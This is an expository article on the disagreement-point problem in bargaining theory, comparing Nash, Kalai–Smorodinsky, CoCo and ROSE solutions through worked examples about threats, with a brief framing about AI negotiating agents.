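# The disagreement point problem in bargaining, and how AI agents might resist threats

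## What the disagreement point is and why it decides the split

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that two parties get if they make no deal. Economists also call it the threat point or the baseline, and each side's payoff at that point is its fallback. In most theories of bargaining, each side first gets its fallback, and a formula then divides the surplus that the deal adds, so a side with a good fallback ends up with more than a side with a poor one.

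The parties therefore have reason to contest where the disagreement point lies, and theorists disagree about where it belongs. Some put it at whatever the parties would ordinarily do without a deal, some at the worst each side can threaten, and some look for a point that no threat can move. The question matters in practice to anyone who builds AI agents to negotiate for people, because the builder has to decide in advance how the agent responds to threats.

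### The bargaining problem and two ways to solve it

The mathematician John Nash gave the bargaining problem its modern form in 1950. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists before him tended to think that the outcome depended on a vague "bargaining ability", and even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, considered it a matter for psychology. To determine the outcome, Nash needed only the set of payoff pairs the parties could reach together and the disagreement point.

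The payoffs are utilities, numbers that measure how much each party wants each outcome, including gambles. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) gives the usual conditions on the set of feasible payoffs. The set is convex because two parties who can agree on either of two deals can also agree to choose between them by tossing a coin. It also contains at least one outcome that leaves neither side worse off than disagreement. A sensible deal lies on the Pareto frontier, which consists of the outcomes where neither side can gain unless the other loses.

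Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that in Nash's model, two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point are the same problem and get the same solution, even if one is about pay and the other about a border. So if the feasible set stays fixed, a threat can affect the deal only by moving the disagreement point.

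The Nash solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If the fallbacks are a and b, and a deal gives the sides x and y, it maximises (x − a)(y − b). Nash did not simply assume this product. He listed properties that a reasonable solution should have and proved that only one rule has them all. In Narahari's version there are five:

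- The outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- Neither side gets less than its fallback.
- Rescaling one side's utilities changes nothing of substance.
- Two sides in symmetric positions get symmetric payoffs.
- Deleting feasible outcomes that the rule would not have chosen anyway leaves its choice alone.

The product is easier to understand in percentages. At the Nash solution, a small step along the frontier that raises one side's gain by 1% lowers the other side's gain by 1%. Anywhere else on the frontier, some small step would raise one side's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

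Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival solution in 1975. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the frontier outcome at which each side gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain over the disagreement point, where "possible" means that the other side still gets at least its fallback. The two rules differ on the last property on Nash's list. Suppose both fallbacks are 0, and the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). Both rules choose (0.75, 0.75). Suppose the feasible set then grows, so that the frontier runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and then drops vertically to (1, 0). Whatever the first side gets, the second side can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), which lowers the second side's payoff from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides about 0.77.

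The choice of formula can matter quite a bit, but the disagreement point often matters more. Suppose the frontier is y = 1 − x², so either side can get at most 1, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The Nash solution maximizes x(1 − x²), so 1 − 3x² = 0 and x = 0.577. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of their largest possible gain. That gain is 1 for each side, so x = y, and solving x = 1 − x² gives x = 0.618.

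If the second side's fallback then rises to 0.5, the product becomes x(0.5 − x²), which is largest at x = 0.408. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the first side can now get at most 0.707, because the second side will not accept less than 0.5. The second side can gain at most 0.5, and each side gets 61.8% of its maximum gain.

| Disagreement point | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
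| (0, 0) | (0.577, 0.667) | (0.618, 0.618) |
| (0, 0.5) | (0.408, 0.833) | (0.437, 0.809) |

Switching from one formula to the other changes either side's payoff by less than 0.05, while moving the disagreement point changes the payoffs by 0.17 to 0.19, roughly four times as much. At the old Nash outcome, the second side's gain was 0.667 measured from its old fallback but is only 0.167 measured from its new one. A step that reduces the first side's gain by 1% now increases the second side's by 4%, so the outcome has to move a long way before the two percentages match again.

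### Side payments

The arithmetic is simpler when the sides can pay each other and both value money at a constant rate. They can then split any total however they like, so it makes sense for them to choose the act with the largest total, T, and then bargain over the transfer.

Let the fallbacks again be a and b. The gains x − a and y − b must add up to T − a − b, whatever the split. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each side gains (T − a − b)/2. Add back the first side's fallback, and its payoff is

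x = (T + a − b) / 2,

or in words: the total, plus one's own fallback, minus the other side's fallback, divided by two. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives exactly the same result, because each side's largest possible gain is the whole surplus and equal fractions of the same amount are equal. The dispute between the two formulas disappears, and only the dispute about the disagreement point remains.

The minus sign in front of b causes the trouble. A side gains half a unit whether it raises its own fallback, a, by 1 or lowers the other side's fallback, b, by 1. It can therefore improve its deal as much by making the other side more desperate as by making itself less dependent. And since only the difference a − b counts, a side can profit from lowering its own fallback, provided it lowers the other side's by more.

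### Alice and Bob

In a small example game, only Bob acts, and he has three options. Either player can pay the other any amount.

| What Bob does | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for himself | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Does what is jointly best | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harms Alice | −100 | 30 | −70 |

Without a payment, Bob works for himself, because 40 is the most he can get. The jointly best act would raise the total by 40 but leave Bob 20 worse off, so Alice has to pay him to do it. He will not accept less than 20, and she will not pay more than 60, because paying 60 would leave her with the same 20 she gets if he works for himself.

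With (20, 40) as the disagreement point, the formula gives Alice (100 + 20 − 40)/2 = 40 and Bob (100 + 40 − 20)/2 = 60. Bob does the jointly best act and Alice pays him 40, halfway between the least he would accept and the most she would pay. Each is 20 better off than without a deal, so Bob gets more than Alice only because he would have more without one.

The harmful act doesn't affect this split. Bob gets 10 less from it than from working for himself, so he would only bring it up as a threat.

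Textbook theory doesn't settle whether (20, 40) is the right disagreement point. Narahari mentions three candidates. The first is some natural equilibrium of the game without a deal, which here means that Bob works for himself. The second is the minmax payoff, the least to which a hostile opponent could hold each side. That is −100 for Alice and 40 for Bob, whom Alice can't stop from working for himself. No single act of Bob's produces the pair (−100, 40), so it is a slightly awkward description of what happens if talks fail. The third candidate is a pair of payoffs derived from the threats that rational players would choose.

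### Three kinds of "no agreement"

Even without any threats, "what happens if there is no deal" can mean that the parties go on haggling, that an outside event ends the talks, or that one party walks away. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties agree because they are impatient, and in the other, because talks might break down. Both models lead to the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes very small, but only if the economist picks the disagreement point that fits the source of the pressure.

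In a numerical example of the breakdown model, two parties divide 100. After each refusal there is a 10% chance that talks collapse for good, in which case one party, the holder, gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Whoever proposes offers just enough that the responder gains nothing by refusing. When the other party proposes, the holder compares the offer with a 10% chance of 30 and a 90% chance of making her own proposal next. In the only consistent solution, she gets 66.8 when she proposes and accepts 63.2 when she responds. As the chance of collapse shrinks towards zero, both numbers approach 65. The side-payment formula gives the same result with fallbacks of 30 and 0. In the lecture slides *ECO2030*, Osborne (2018) calls the general result "split the difference".

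Suppose instead that talks never collapse by accident, but the holder can leave at any time and collect 30 elsewhere. If nobody leaves and nobody agrees, both get nothing. Without the option to leave, two equally patient parties who can make offers quickly would settle at about 50 each. The option to collect 30 doesn't change that split. She can threaten to leave unless she gets 65, but the other party knows that she would rather stay for about 50 than leave for 30. The outside option only sets a minimum on her share. If it were worth 60, she would leave rather than take 50, so the other party would have to offer her 60 and keep 40. If the 60 were instead her fallback in case talks collapsed by accident, she would get 80.

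Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, distinguish disagreement payoffs from outside options by their roles in Nash's formula. The formula subtracts each party's disagreement payoff from what that party gets in a deal, then maximises the product of these gains. Outside options only rule out some deals. A slightly better disagreement payoff therefore always gets a party a better deal, while a slightly better outside option usually makes no difference.

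The right reading of the disagreement point depends on what the parties would do while they have no deal. The survey by Binmore and colleagues gives the example of wage talks, where the disagreement payoffs should be what the worker and the firm receive during a strike. If they produce 100 a week together, and during the strike she can earn 30 a week from odd jobs while the firm earns nothing, she should get 65. If she could earn the 30 only by quitting to work at another firm, she should get 50. Breakdown payoffs are the right choice when something beyond the parties' control could end the talks, such as a rival reaching the market first.

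Real cases combine delay with a risk of breakdown. If the parties are equally patient and the risk of breakdown is as large as the discount rate, the survey's formula puts the fallback halfway between the payoff from endless delay and the payoff from breakdown. The holder's 30 then counts as 15, and she gets 57.5. Patience also affects the split directly. With no risk of breakdown, a party that discounts the future at twice the other's rate gets a third of the surplus instead of half.

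The result that outside options act as floors depends on when a party can leave and whether she can commit to leaving. It holds if she can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. If she can leave just after the other side has refused *her* offer, she can present that offer as final, and the model then has several equilibria, in some of which the other side believes her. Commitment would weaken the result even more. A worker who could bind herself to quit unless she got 90 would get 90, since the firm prefers 10 to nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that people can often make such commitments. The survey adopts his view, and much of the case for treating outside options as floors depends on it.

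If Bob works for himself every day until he and Alice reach a deal, they receive (20, 40) during the talks. That is the disagreement point, and they split the total (40, 60). But if Bob has to sit idle while they talk, both get nothing in the meantime, and he can work for himself only by ending the talks for good. Then 20 and 40 are only the minimums each would accept. An equal split of 100 gives both of them more than that, so the result is (50, 50). Bob gets 10 less than in the first case, although the payoffs in the table are the same. The first case is more natural for this game, which supports the (40, 60) split.

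### Do people bargain this way?

Experiments partly support the theory. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared two predictions about outside options. The conventional method treats them as disagreement payoffs, while the strategic prediction is that they are irrelevant unless someone would really leave. The strategic prediction did better, so people do seem to notice when a threat to walk away is empty.

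Bargainers respond less than they should to true fallbacks, however. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had subjects bargain over a sum of money with changing opponents. The experimenters randomly drew unequal disagreement payoffs for each round, and both subjects knew these payoffs and the sum at stake. Some subjects played a game in which each side named a demand, and both received their disagreement payoffs if the demands were incompatible. Others bargained in a less structured way.

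In both games, subjects responded only about half as much as predicted to changes in their own or their opponent's disagreement payoff. Under the side-payment formula, a player whose disagreement payoff rises by 10 should get 5 more from the deal, so half the predicted response is about 2.5. The gap persisted in late rounds, after subjects had practiced, and under moderate changes in the stakes. Risk aversion could not explain it. Anbarci and Feltovich could account for their main results with a simple model in which people also care about what the other person gets.

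If that result carried over to Alice and Bob, their deal would be nearer (45, 55) than (40, 60), and Bob would gain only half as much from his better fallback as the formula predicts. The experiment also bears on the minus sign in the formula, because subjects gained about as much from an opponent's poor fallback as from a good one of their own, though both gains were smaller than predicted. However, those opponents had poor fallbacks because of a random draw, and subjects might well react differently to a bargainer who had deliberately lowered their fallback.

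## The view that the strongest threats set the disagreement point

In Nash's original model, the parties take the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) lets them choose it. Each side first commits to an act it will carry out if the talks fail. Nash calls this act a threat even when it is harmless. Each side then learns the other's threat, and each names a demand. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for. If they aren't, both sides carry out their threats, and the resulting payoffs are the disagreement point.

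### How the game gets a single answer

Players choose their threats based on the deal they expect to follow, so the demands are easiest to analyze first. Suppose the threats lead to the disagreement point (20, 40), as when Bob works for himself. If Alice demands 30 of the 100, Bob's best reply is to demand 70, and her best reply to that is to demand 30. So (30, 70) is an equilibrium, as is every other division of the 100 that gives both players more than their disagreement payoffs.

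Nash narrowed this down by making the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible, so that a player who asks for more runs a larger risk of ending up with only the fallback. Suppose one extra unit adds five percentage points to that risk. At (30, 70), Alice would gain 10 over her fallback, so the added risk lowers her expected gain by about 0.5. That is less than the extra unit is worth, so she should ask for more. Bob would gain 30, so the risk from his last unit lowers his expected gain by about 1.5. That is more than the unit is worth, so he should ask for less. At (40, 60), each would gain 20, and the added risk lowers each player's expected gain by about 1, which is what an extra unit is worth.

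As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, strengthen the justification for this step by working out a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue.

Both players can now foresee the deal that any pair of threats leads to. That deal always lies on the Pareto frontier, so a threat that gets one side a better deal gets the other side a worse one. The players therefore have no common interest when they choose threats, as in chess. Nash proved that this contest has an equilibrium. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) summarizes his result and explains that there may be several best threats, but they all lead to the same final payoffs.

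### The calculation with side payments

In the side-payment formula only the difference between the fallbacks, a − b, matters, so Alice wants it to be as large as possible and Bob wants it as small as possible. Write A and B for what Alice and Bob get from any combination of acts. The threat contest is then a zero-sum game in which Alice's payoff is A − B. Von Neumann's minmax theorem says that such a game has a value: a number that one side can guarantee and the other can stop it from exceeding. Call that number δ, and call the largest total that the players can reach together σ (the T of the earlier formula). Then

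Alice's share = (σ + δ) / 2 and Bob's share = (σ − δ) / 2.

In the example game only Bob acts, so he picks the act with the smallest A − B. The difference is −20 if he works for himself, 60 if he does what is jointly best, and −130 if he harms Alice, so he threatens to harm her. With σ = 100 and δ = −130, Alice gets −15 and Bob gets 115.

In the end, Bob does the jointly best act, which gives him 20, and Alice pays him 95. Both are 85 better off than if he had carried out the threat, but Alice is 35 worse off than if the two had never spoken and Bob had worked for himself.

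The minmax pair from the previous section, (−100, 40), gives a slightly different answer, (−20, 120), because it leaves out Bob's own loss from carrying out the harm. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) consider it an advantage of Nash's approach that it counts the threatener's own loss. In one of their examples, a player can threaten to reduce both sides' payoffs to zero, and under Nash's approach the two sides then split a total of 6 equally. If carrying out the threat also lowers her own payoff by 1, her share drops from 3 to 2.5. The minmax method would give her 3.5 in both cases.

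Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach Nash's result by another route. They split every game into a cooperative part, in which both players get the average of their two payoffs, and a competitive part, which contains what is left over. For Alice and Bob the two parts look like this:

| What Bob does | Cooperative part (each) | Competitive part (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
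| Works for himself | 30 | (−10, 10) |
| Does what is jointly best | 50 | (30, −30) |
| Harms Alice | −35 | (−65, 65) |

The players take the best outcome of the cooperative part, which gives them 50 each. They then add the value of the competitive part, in which Bob would choose the harm, so 65 passes from Alice to Bob. The sum is again (−15, 115) and is called the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. When side payments are possible, the solutions that Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten proposed for games with threats all equal the CoCo value.

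A player's strongest threat may be what they would do anyway without a deal. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe two hot-dog vendors who choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they split the customers equally if they go to the same place. Without a deal, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Together they could earn $680 if the $3 vendor had the beach to himself and the other went to the airport. Going to the beach is also each vendor's best threat, so the CoCo value adds half of the extra $280 to each vendor's ordinary earnings, giving them $440 and $240. Threats change the split only if a player has an action that shifts the difference in payoffs further in their favor than ordinary play does.

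### The case for counting threats

The main argument for this view is that bargainers who can commit will use any threat that improves their share. In Nash's game, Bob gets 60 if he plans to work for himself after a failed negotiation and 115 if he commits to the harm. Anyone who puts the disagreement point at (20, 40) has to explain why he would give up the extra 55. If someone proposes (40, 60) as a sensible compromise, Bob can refuse, commit to the harm and expect nearly twice as much.

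A more practical argument is that the calculation needs only the table of payoffs. To use "ordinary play" as the disagreement point, one has to define ordinary play, and many games have several equilibria to choose from. The CoCo value is unique, and a computer can find it quickly even in large games.

There are axioms behind it too. Kalai and Kalai list five, and only the CoCo value satisfies them all:

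- The shares add up to the largest possible total.
- A player who gets more than the opponent in every cell of the payoff table also gets the larger share.
- Adding a constant to one player's payoffs everywhere adds the same constant to that player's share.
- A new option that only mixes two existing ones changes nothing.
- A new option never lowers the share of the player who has it.

They defend the last axiom by saying that an arbitrator should encourage players to reveal their options, since this helps to maximise the total. That is a good reason to reward Bob for revealing the jointly best act, but a poor reason to reward him for revealing the harm, which the players would never use to raise the total. The axiom alone requires only that the harm not count against him, but together with the other four it implies that he gets 115.

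The argument from commitment also depends on what the players can commit to. Nash lets them commit to threats but not to demands. Suppose Alice could commit, before Bob made any threat, to never paying more than 40. Bob would then get 60 by accepting and only 30 by harming her, so harming her would not help him.

### Would Bob carry out the harm?

One objection is that once the talks have failed, carrying out the threat would leave Bob 10 worse off and gain him nothing. If Alice expects him to act in his own interest at that point, she can ignore the threat. Nash avoids this problem by assuming that players can't take back a threat once they have chosen it.

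Abreu and Pearce answer in their 2015 paper that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's original setting. Their 2007 paper details the mechanism. In every round, the players choose an act and a demand, and they collect that round's payoffs while they bargain. At any time they can sign an enforceable contract that settles everything from then on. Each player also has a small chance of being stubborn by nature, keeping to a fixed demand and a fixed way of acting until the other gives in. Ordinary players pretend to be stubborn, and the bargaining becomes a war of attrition.

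In such a war, each side gives in at a rate that makes the other just willing to wait. Bob's rate of giving in equals the interest rate times what Alice loses per round by not accepting his offer, divided by what she would gain per round if he gave in. The longer he holds out, the more likely it seems that he really is stubborn, and that probability grows at the same rate. A bargainer therefore benefits from making the other side lose more by waiting and from keeping its own demand moderate.

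Suppose Bob demands 115, which leaves Alice −15, and harms her in every round while he waits. Alice holds out for 40, which leaves him 60. She loses 85 in each round of waiting and would gain 55 if he gave in, so Bob's reputation grows at 85/55, or about 1.5, times the interest rate. He loses only 30 a round and would also gain 55 if she gave in, so Alice's reputation grows at about 0.5 times the interest rate, almost three times slower than his. When the initial chance of stubbornness is tiny, this difference makes Alice almost certain to give in at the start.

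The same arithmetic limits how much Bob can demand. If he demands 150 while Alice holds out for −15, his rate is about 1.4 and hers is 2.4, so he gives in. As the chance that a player is stubborn approaches zero, both players' payoffs approach those of Nash's threat game.

This is a good explanation of why Bob would keep giving up 10 a round to cause harm he doesn't enjoy. If he stopped, he would reveal that he was bluffing, and could then expect no more than Alice was already offering. But the explanation requires a long relationship, enforced contracts, and a real possibility that people like Bob are stubborn in just this way. Without contracts, a vast range of splits can be equilibria even if some players may be stubborn. If Alice and Bob meet only once, Bob needs some other way to commit, and without one, the objection still holds.

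### A reward for inventing harm

People worry more that the rule rewards inventing new ways to hurt others. Suppose Bob discovers an act that costs him nothing and that Alice would pay 1,000 to avoid. Her fallback drops from 20 to −980 while his stays at 40. The split becomes (−460, 560), so Bob gets 500 more than the 60 he would get without threats. He would spend up to 500 to acquire such a power, and Alice would spend up to 500 to keep it from him, but none of this spending adds to the total.

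Defenders can reply that the formula at least subtracts the harm to the threatener from the harm to the victim. Bob's original threat lowers Alice's fallback by 120 and his own by 10, so he gains half the difference, or 55. A threat that hurts the threatener as much as the victim gains him nothing. Defenders can also say that the incentive to arm comes from people's ability to commit to threats, and would exist even if nobody had written the formula down. This second reply is only partly right, because how much people arm also depends on how they expect to divide things afterwards.

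Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, model two sides who claim the same land. Each side first divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. More guns give a side a better chance of winning a fight over the land, but both sides prefer to divide it peacefully, and they know in advance which rule they will use to do so. Under "split the surplus", both gain the same amount over what they would expect from fighting. Under "equal sacrifice", both give up the same amount from the best deal they could hope for. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lies between these two.

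If the two sides are identical, each gets half of the land under all three rules, so their guns don't change the division. But they make the most guns and get the lowest payoffs under split the surplus, and they make the fewest guns and get the highest payoffs under equal sacrifice. Under split the surplus, a side's guns directly increase its claim, while both sides share the loss of output. Under equal sacrifice, a side's guns reduce the best deal it could get and help it only indirectly, by also reducing the other side's best deal. In numerical examples, large differences between the sides could change this ranking, but split the surplus was never best for both.

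Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can do real good, even when the diplomats who appeal to them sound self-serving. In their model, the rules give different splits because additional land is worth less to a side the more land it already has. Their remedy wouldn't help Alice, because with side payments all three rules give the same split. If the disagreement point is (−100, 30), the most Alice could get is 70 and the most Bob could get is 200. Equal sacrifice subtracts 85 from each of these, which again gives (−15, 115). To weaken Bob's incentive to arm, Alice and Bob would have to change the disagreement point itself.

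It is also unclear how much the power to destroy payoffs helps a bargainer in practice. Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, had 742 people on an online work platform bargain in pairs over 100 tokens. Pairs had 60 seconds to exchange offers in each of up to eleven rounds, and both the pairs and the disagreement payoffs changed between rounds. In the baseline version, a pair that failed to agree received the disagreement payoffs. In another version, one player could respond to a failed negotiation by cutting the partner's payoff to 0 and their own to 9. In a third, that player first had to switch this option on, and could do so during the talks, where the partner would see it.

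Since using the option always cost its holder money, a selfish player would never use it, and a partner who knew this would ignore it. But people sometimes did use it, and their partners expected them to use it more often than they did. In the third version, partners raised their offers by about 8 tokens after seeing the option switched on. Holders who reached a deal got better terms on average than in the baseline.

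Even so, their average payoff hardly changed, and their partners lost about 2.5 tokens a round when the option was always available. Total payoffs fell by 3% to 4%. Part of the loss came from actual destruction, although this happened in fewer than 3% of negotiations. Another part came from frightened partners who agreed to split 100 tokens when the two would have received 110 or 120 together without a deal.

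These gains are much smaller than Nash's formula predicts. In rounds where the holder would get 30 tokens without a deal and the partner 60, a holder who could commit to destruction should see their share rise from 35 to 54.5. The actual gain was 1.8 tokens when the option was always available, too little to distinguish from chance, and 6.7 when the holder had to switch it on. This isn't a fair test of Nash's game, because the holders couldn't commit to destruction or build a reputation with anonymous, changing partners. But the results do suggest that the power to destroy, without commitment, brings its owner little benefit and still leaves everyone else worse off.

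### Predicting a bargain and judging it

In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed using game theory to settle disputes fairly. In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet in neighbouring rooms, and each disturbs the other. Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while Luke would rather have silence. Braithwaite's method gives Matthew more evenings to play, because failing to agree would hurt him less. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this rewards Matthew for his threat advantage, which is no basis for justice.

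Rawls's objection is convincing about fairness, and more so for Bob than for Matthew, because Matthew at least wants to play his trumpet. But it doesn't show that (−15, 115) is a bad prediction. Kohlberg and Neyman use the same solution to value a public official's power to grant building permits when people can pay bribes. Their answer may be a good estimate of the bribes without implying that the official deserves them.

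Some of the literature blurs this distinction. Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, call the CoCo value fair, meaning that it reflects the players' strategic positions. They also note that it can give a player less than she would get in equilibrium without an agreement, as happens to Alice. Someone who thinks Bob's ability to hurt Alice gives him no claim on her money will not call that fair, even if the formula treats both players evenly.

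Prediction and fairness are harder to separate when an arbitrator depends on the parties' consent. If Bob can commit to the harm and expects to get 115 by bargaining without an arbitrator, he won't agree to one who would award him 60. A court that can compel him to appear, and punish him for the harm, doesn't have to offer him anything for giving up the threat.

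## The view that threats should not count

Alice has no court to protect her, but she could refuse to bargain from any position that Bob reached by threatening her. The philosopher David Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, made such a refusal part of fair bargaining. He rejected the threat point as a starting point. He also rejected the outcome of ordinary non-cooperative play, because people may already be preying on each other there. In his view, nobody may use in bargaining what they gained by making someone else worse off. *Right constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) explains that "worse off" means worse off than that person could expect to be if the other were absent. If Alice would also have 20 without Bob, his working for himself does not make her worse off, so the disagreement point is (20, 40) and the split is (40, 60). If his work pollutes her garden and she would otherwise have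 30, he owes her 10 in compensation. The disagreement point is then (30, 30) and the split is (50, 50).

Gauthier's best-known illustration is a society of masters and slaves. The masters live off the slaves' work, but coercion burdens the masters and hurts the slaves. Both groups would gain if the masters gave up force and the slaves agreed to go on serving. But the former slaves would then have no reason to keep the agreement, since only force had made it attractive. Gauthier concludes that cooperation that starts from coercion tends to be unstable. The argument is weaker against Bob, because he can still harm Alice after they have made a deal.

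One could also defend Gauthier's starting point with the arming objection, that people will invest in the power to hurt if it improves their share. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, replies that the parties could bargain from a hypothetical fight, calculated from their natural abilities without weapons or defences, so that nobody could improve their share by arming. Bob would still profit from a harm he was born able to do, so Alice needs a different argument against old threats like this than against newly invented ones.

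### Falling back on an equilibrium

Diffractor, a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, proposed a disagreement point that doesn't require anyone to judge who has wronged whom. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the parties fall back on an equilibrium if talks fail, with each doing what is best for itself given what the other does. They split the gain from a deal equally, so Alice and Bob again end up at (40, 60).

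On this view, Bob would regret having picked the harm as his fallback if talks started to fail, but would be content to carry out an equilibrium fallback.

Diffractor's proposal gives up one of the axioms behind the CoCo value, that gaining an option never lowers a player's share. The counterexample is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If he gains a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that he swerve some of the time. Similarly, Alice might pay Bob if he couldn't help harming her, but refuse if he could do something else.

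Chicken also exposes a fault in the proposal, because a game may have many equilibria. Suppose that if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 10 and the second gets 0. If both swerve, each gets 6, and if they crash, each gets −20. There is one equilibrium in which the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and another in which they do the reverse. Swerving together gives the largest total, 12, which the drivers can divide using side payments. The fallbacks (10, 0) then lead to a split of (11, 1), and (0, 10) leads to (1, 11). Diffractor had no principled way to choose between equilibria. Diffractor recommends correlated equilibria, in which the players can coordinate through a shared random signal, partly because computers can find them quickly, but this makes the set of candidates larger.

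A small change in Bob's payoff from harming Alice can also shift the split abruptly. If harming her gave him a payoff of 39, he would still prefer to work for himself, and the split would be (40, 60). At 41, harming her would be his best act, so the disagreement point would move to (−100, 41) and the split to (−20.5, 120.5). If Bob could acquire a taste for cruelty that raised this payoff from 30 to 41, he would double his income. A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* noticed this incentive to change one's preferences before bargaining, but didn't consider it a very strong objection.

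The commenter's main objection concerns agents that choose a whole policy in advance instead of deciding afresh at each step. Such an agent can judge a fallback by the policy's overall payoff, including the deals the fallback helps bring about, so it has reason to pick the harsher one. Bob's numbers support this. Suppose talks fail with some fixed probability, and otherwise Alice agrees to the Nash split for whatever fallback he has chosen. By committing to the harm, Bob gains 55 when talks succeed and loses 10 when they fail, so committing is worthwhile unless talks fail more than about 85% of the time.

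Occasional breakdowns are therefore not enough to make Bob prefer the equilibrium fallback. Alice has to make the harm useless to him by committing to ignore it. But Bob can commit too. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, points out that the target and the threatener seem to face the same choice of whether to let their own strategy depend on the other's. Alice wants to commit to never paying so that Bob doesn't bother to threaten her, while Bob wants to commit to threatening regardless so that she has to pay. If both succeed, they end up at (−100, 30).

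Refusal is also harder to sustain in a large population. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman raised this problem against Gauthier, who thought rational people would turn down unfair deals. Koons explains that someone who accepts unfair deals still benefits from the deterrence others provide by refusing, and can also trade with people who offer such deals. His remedy is to refuse to deal not only with those who offer unfair terms but also with those who accept them. That works if nearly everyone does it, but a lone refuser would have few people left to trade with.

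### The ROSE value when only Bob acts

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, gives a single answer whenever the sides can pay each other, and that answer doesn't jump when the payoffs change slightly. In the simplest case, only Bob acts, and Alice can only pay him. Bob gets the most he could get for himself without a deal, and Alice gets the rest of the largest total they could reach together. In the example game, that means 40 for Bob and 60 for Alice. Bob does the act with the largest total, which gives him 20, and Alice pays him another 20, plus perhaps a cent so that he prefers the deal.

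The harmful act doesn't affect this split, because it would give Bob only 30. If it gave him 41, the split would be (59, 41), a change of 1, compared with 60.5 under the equilibrium rule.

Diffractor proved that this is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- Both players get at least what they can guarantee on their own.
- An option that duplicates an existing one changes nothing.
- The shares add up to the largest possible total.
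- Bob never loses by having more options.
- If Bob gains a costless power to destroy payoffs, the split stays the same.

The proof starts with a simpler game and turns it into the real one. In the simpler game, Bob can do the jointly best act, which gives (80, 20), or press a button that gives (60, 40). He can guarantee himself 40 by pressing the button. Alice can guarantee herself 60 by refusing to pay, because both options give her at least that much. These guarantees add up to 100, the largest possible total, so the split has to be (60, 40).

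Suppose Bob can also destroy any amount of either player's payoff at no cost. By the fifth condition, the split stays the same. We can then add the two acts from the original table that are still missing. Working for himself gives (20, 40), which Bob could already bring about by pressing the button and destroying 40 of Alice's payoff. The harm gives (−100, 30), which he could already bring about by pressing the button and destroying 160 of hers and 10 of his own. Both acts duplicate options he already has, so the split is still (60, 40).

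Finally, Bob loses the button and the power to destroy. With fewer options, he can't get more than 40. He can still work for himself, so he can't get less than 40 either. Alice gets the other 60, and Bob's options are now the ones in the original table.

The fifth condition matters most. It rules out the CoCo value, under which a player gains a great deal from being able to destroy the other's payoff without lowering their own. It also causes trouble for the equilibrium rule. If Bob can destroy Alice's payoff without lowering his own, he doesn't care whether he does, so any amount of destruction is an equilibrium fallback. Diffractor defends the condition on the grounds that if Alice reacts when Bob brings a gun, she encourages him to bring one. That is a good reason for Alice to adopt a rule that meets the condition if others can see that she has adopted it, but it won't deter Bob if he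 has already committed to shooting.

### When both sides can act

"Never give in to threats" is an ambiguous rule when both sides can act. In Chicken, each driver can regard the other's refusal to swerve as a threat and ignore it. If both do this, they crash. The rule is clearer when we know who commits first. The ROSE (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) value averages the results of the two possible orders.

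Suppose Alice commits first. She picks an act and offers Bob just enough to make him do what is best for the two of them instead of what is best for him. From any given act she can therefore extract the largest total still available, minus the most that Bob could then get for himself. Let v be the largest amount she can extract from any of her acts, or from a random mixture of them. Bob, moving second, lets her have v, proposes the best joint plan and keeps whatever is left. Let w be the amount that Bob can extract when he moves first, and let σ again be the largest total. Alice gets v in one order and σ − w in the other, so on average

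Alice's share = (σ + v − w) / 2 and Bob's share = (σ + w − v) / 2.

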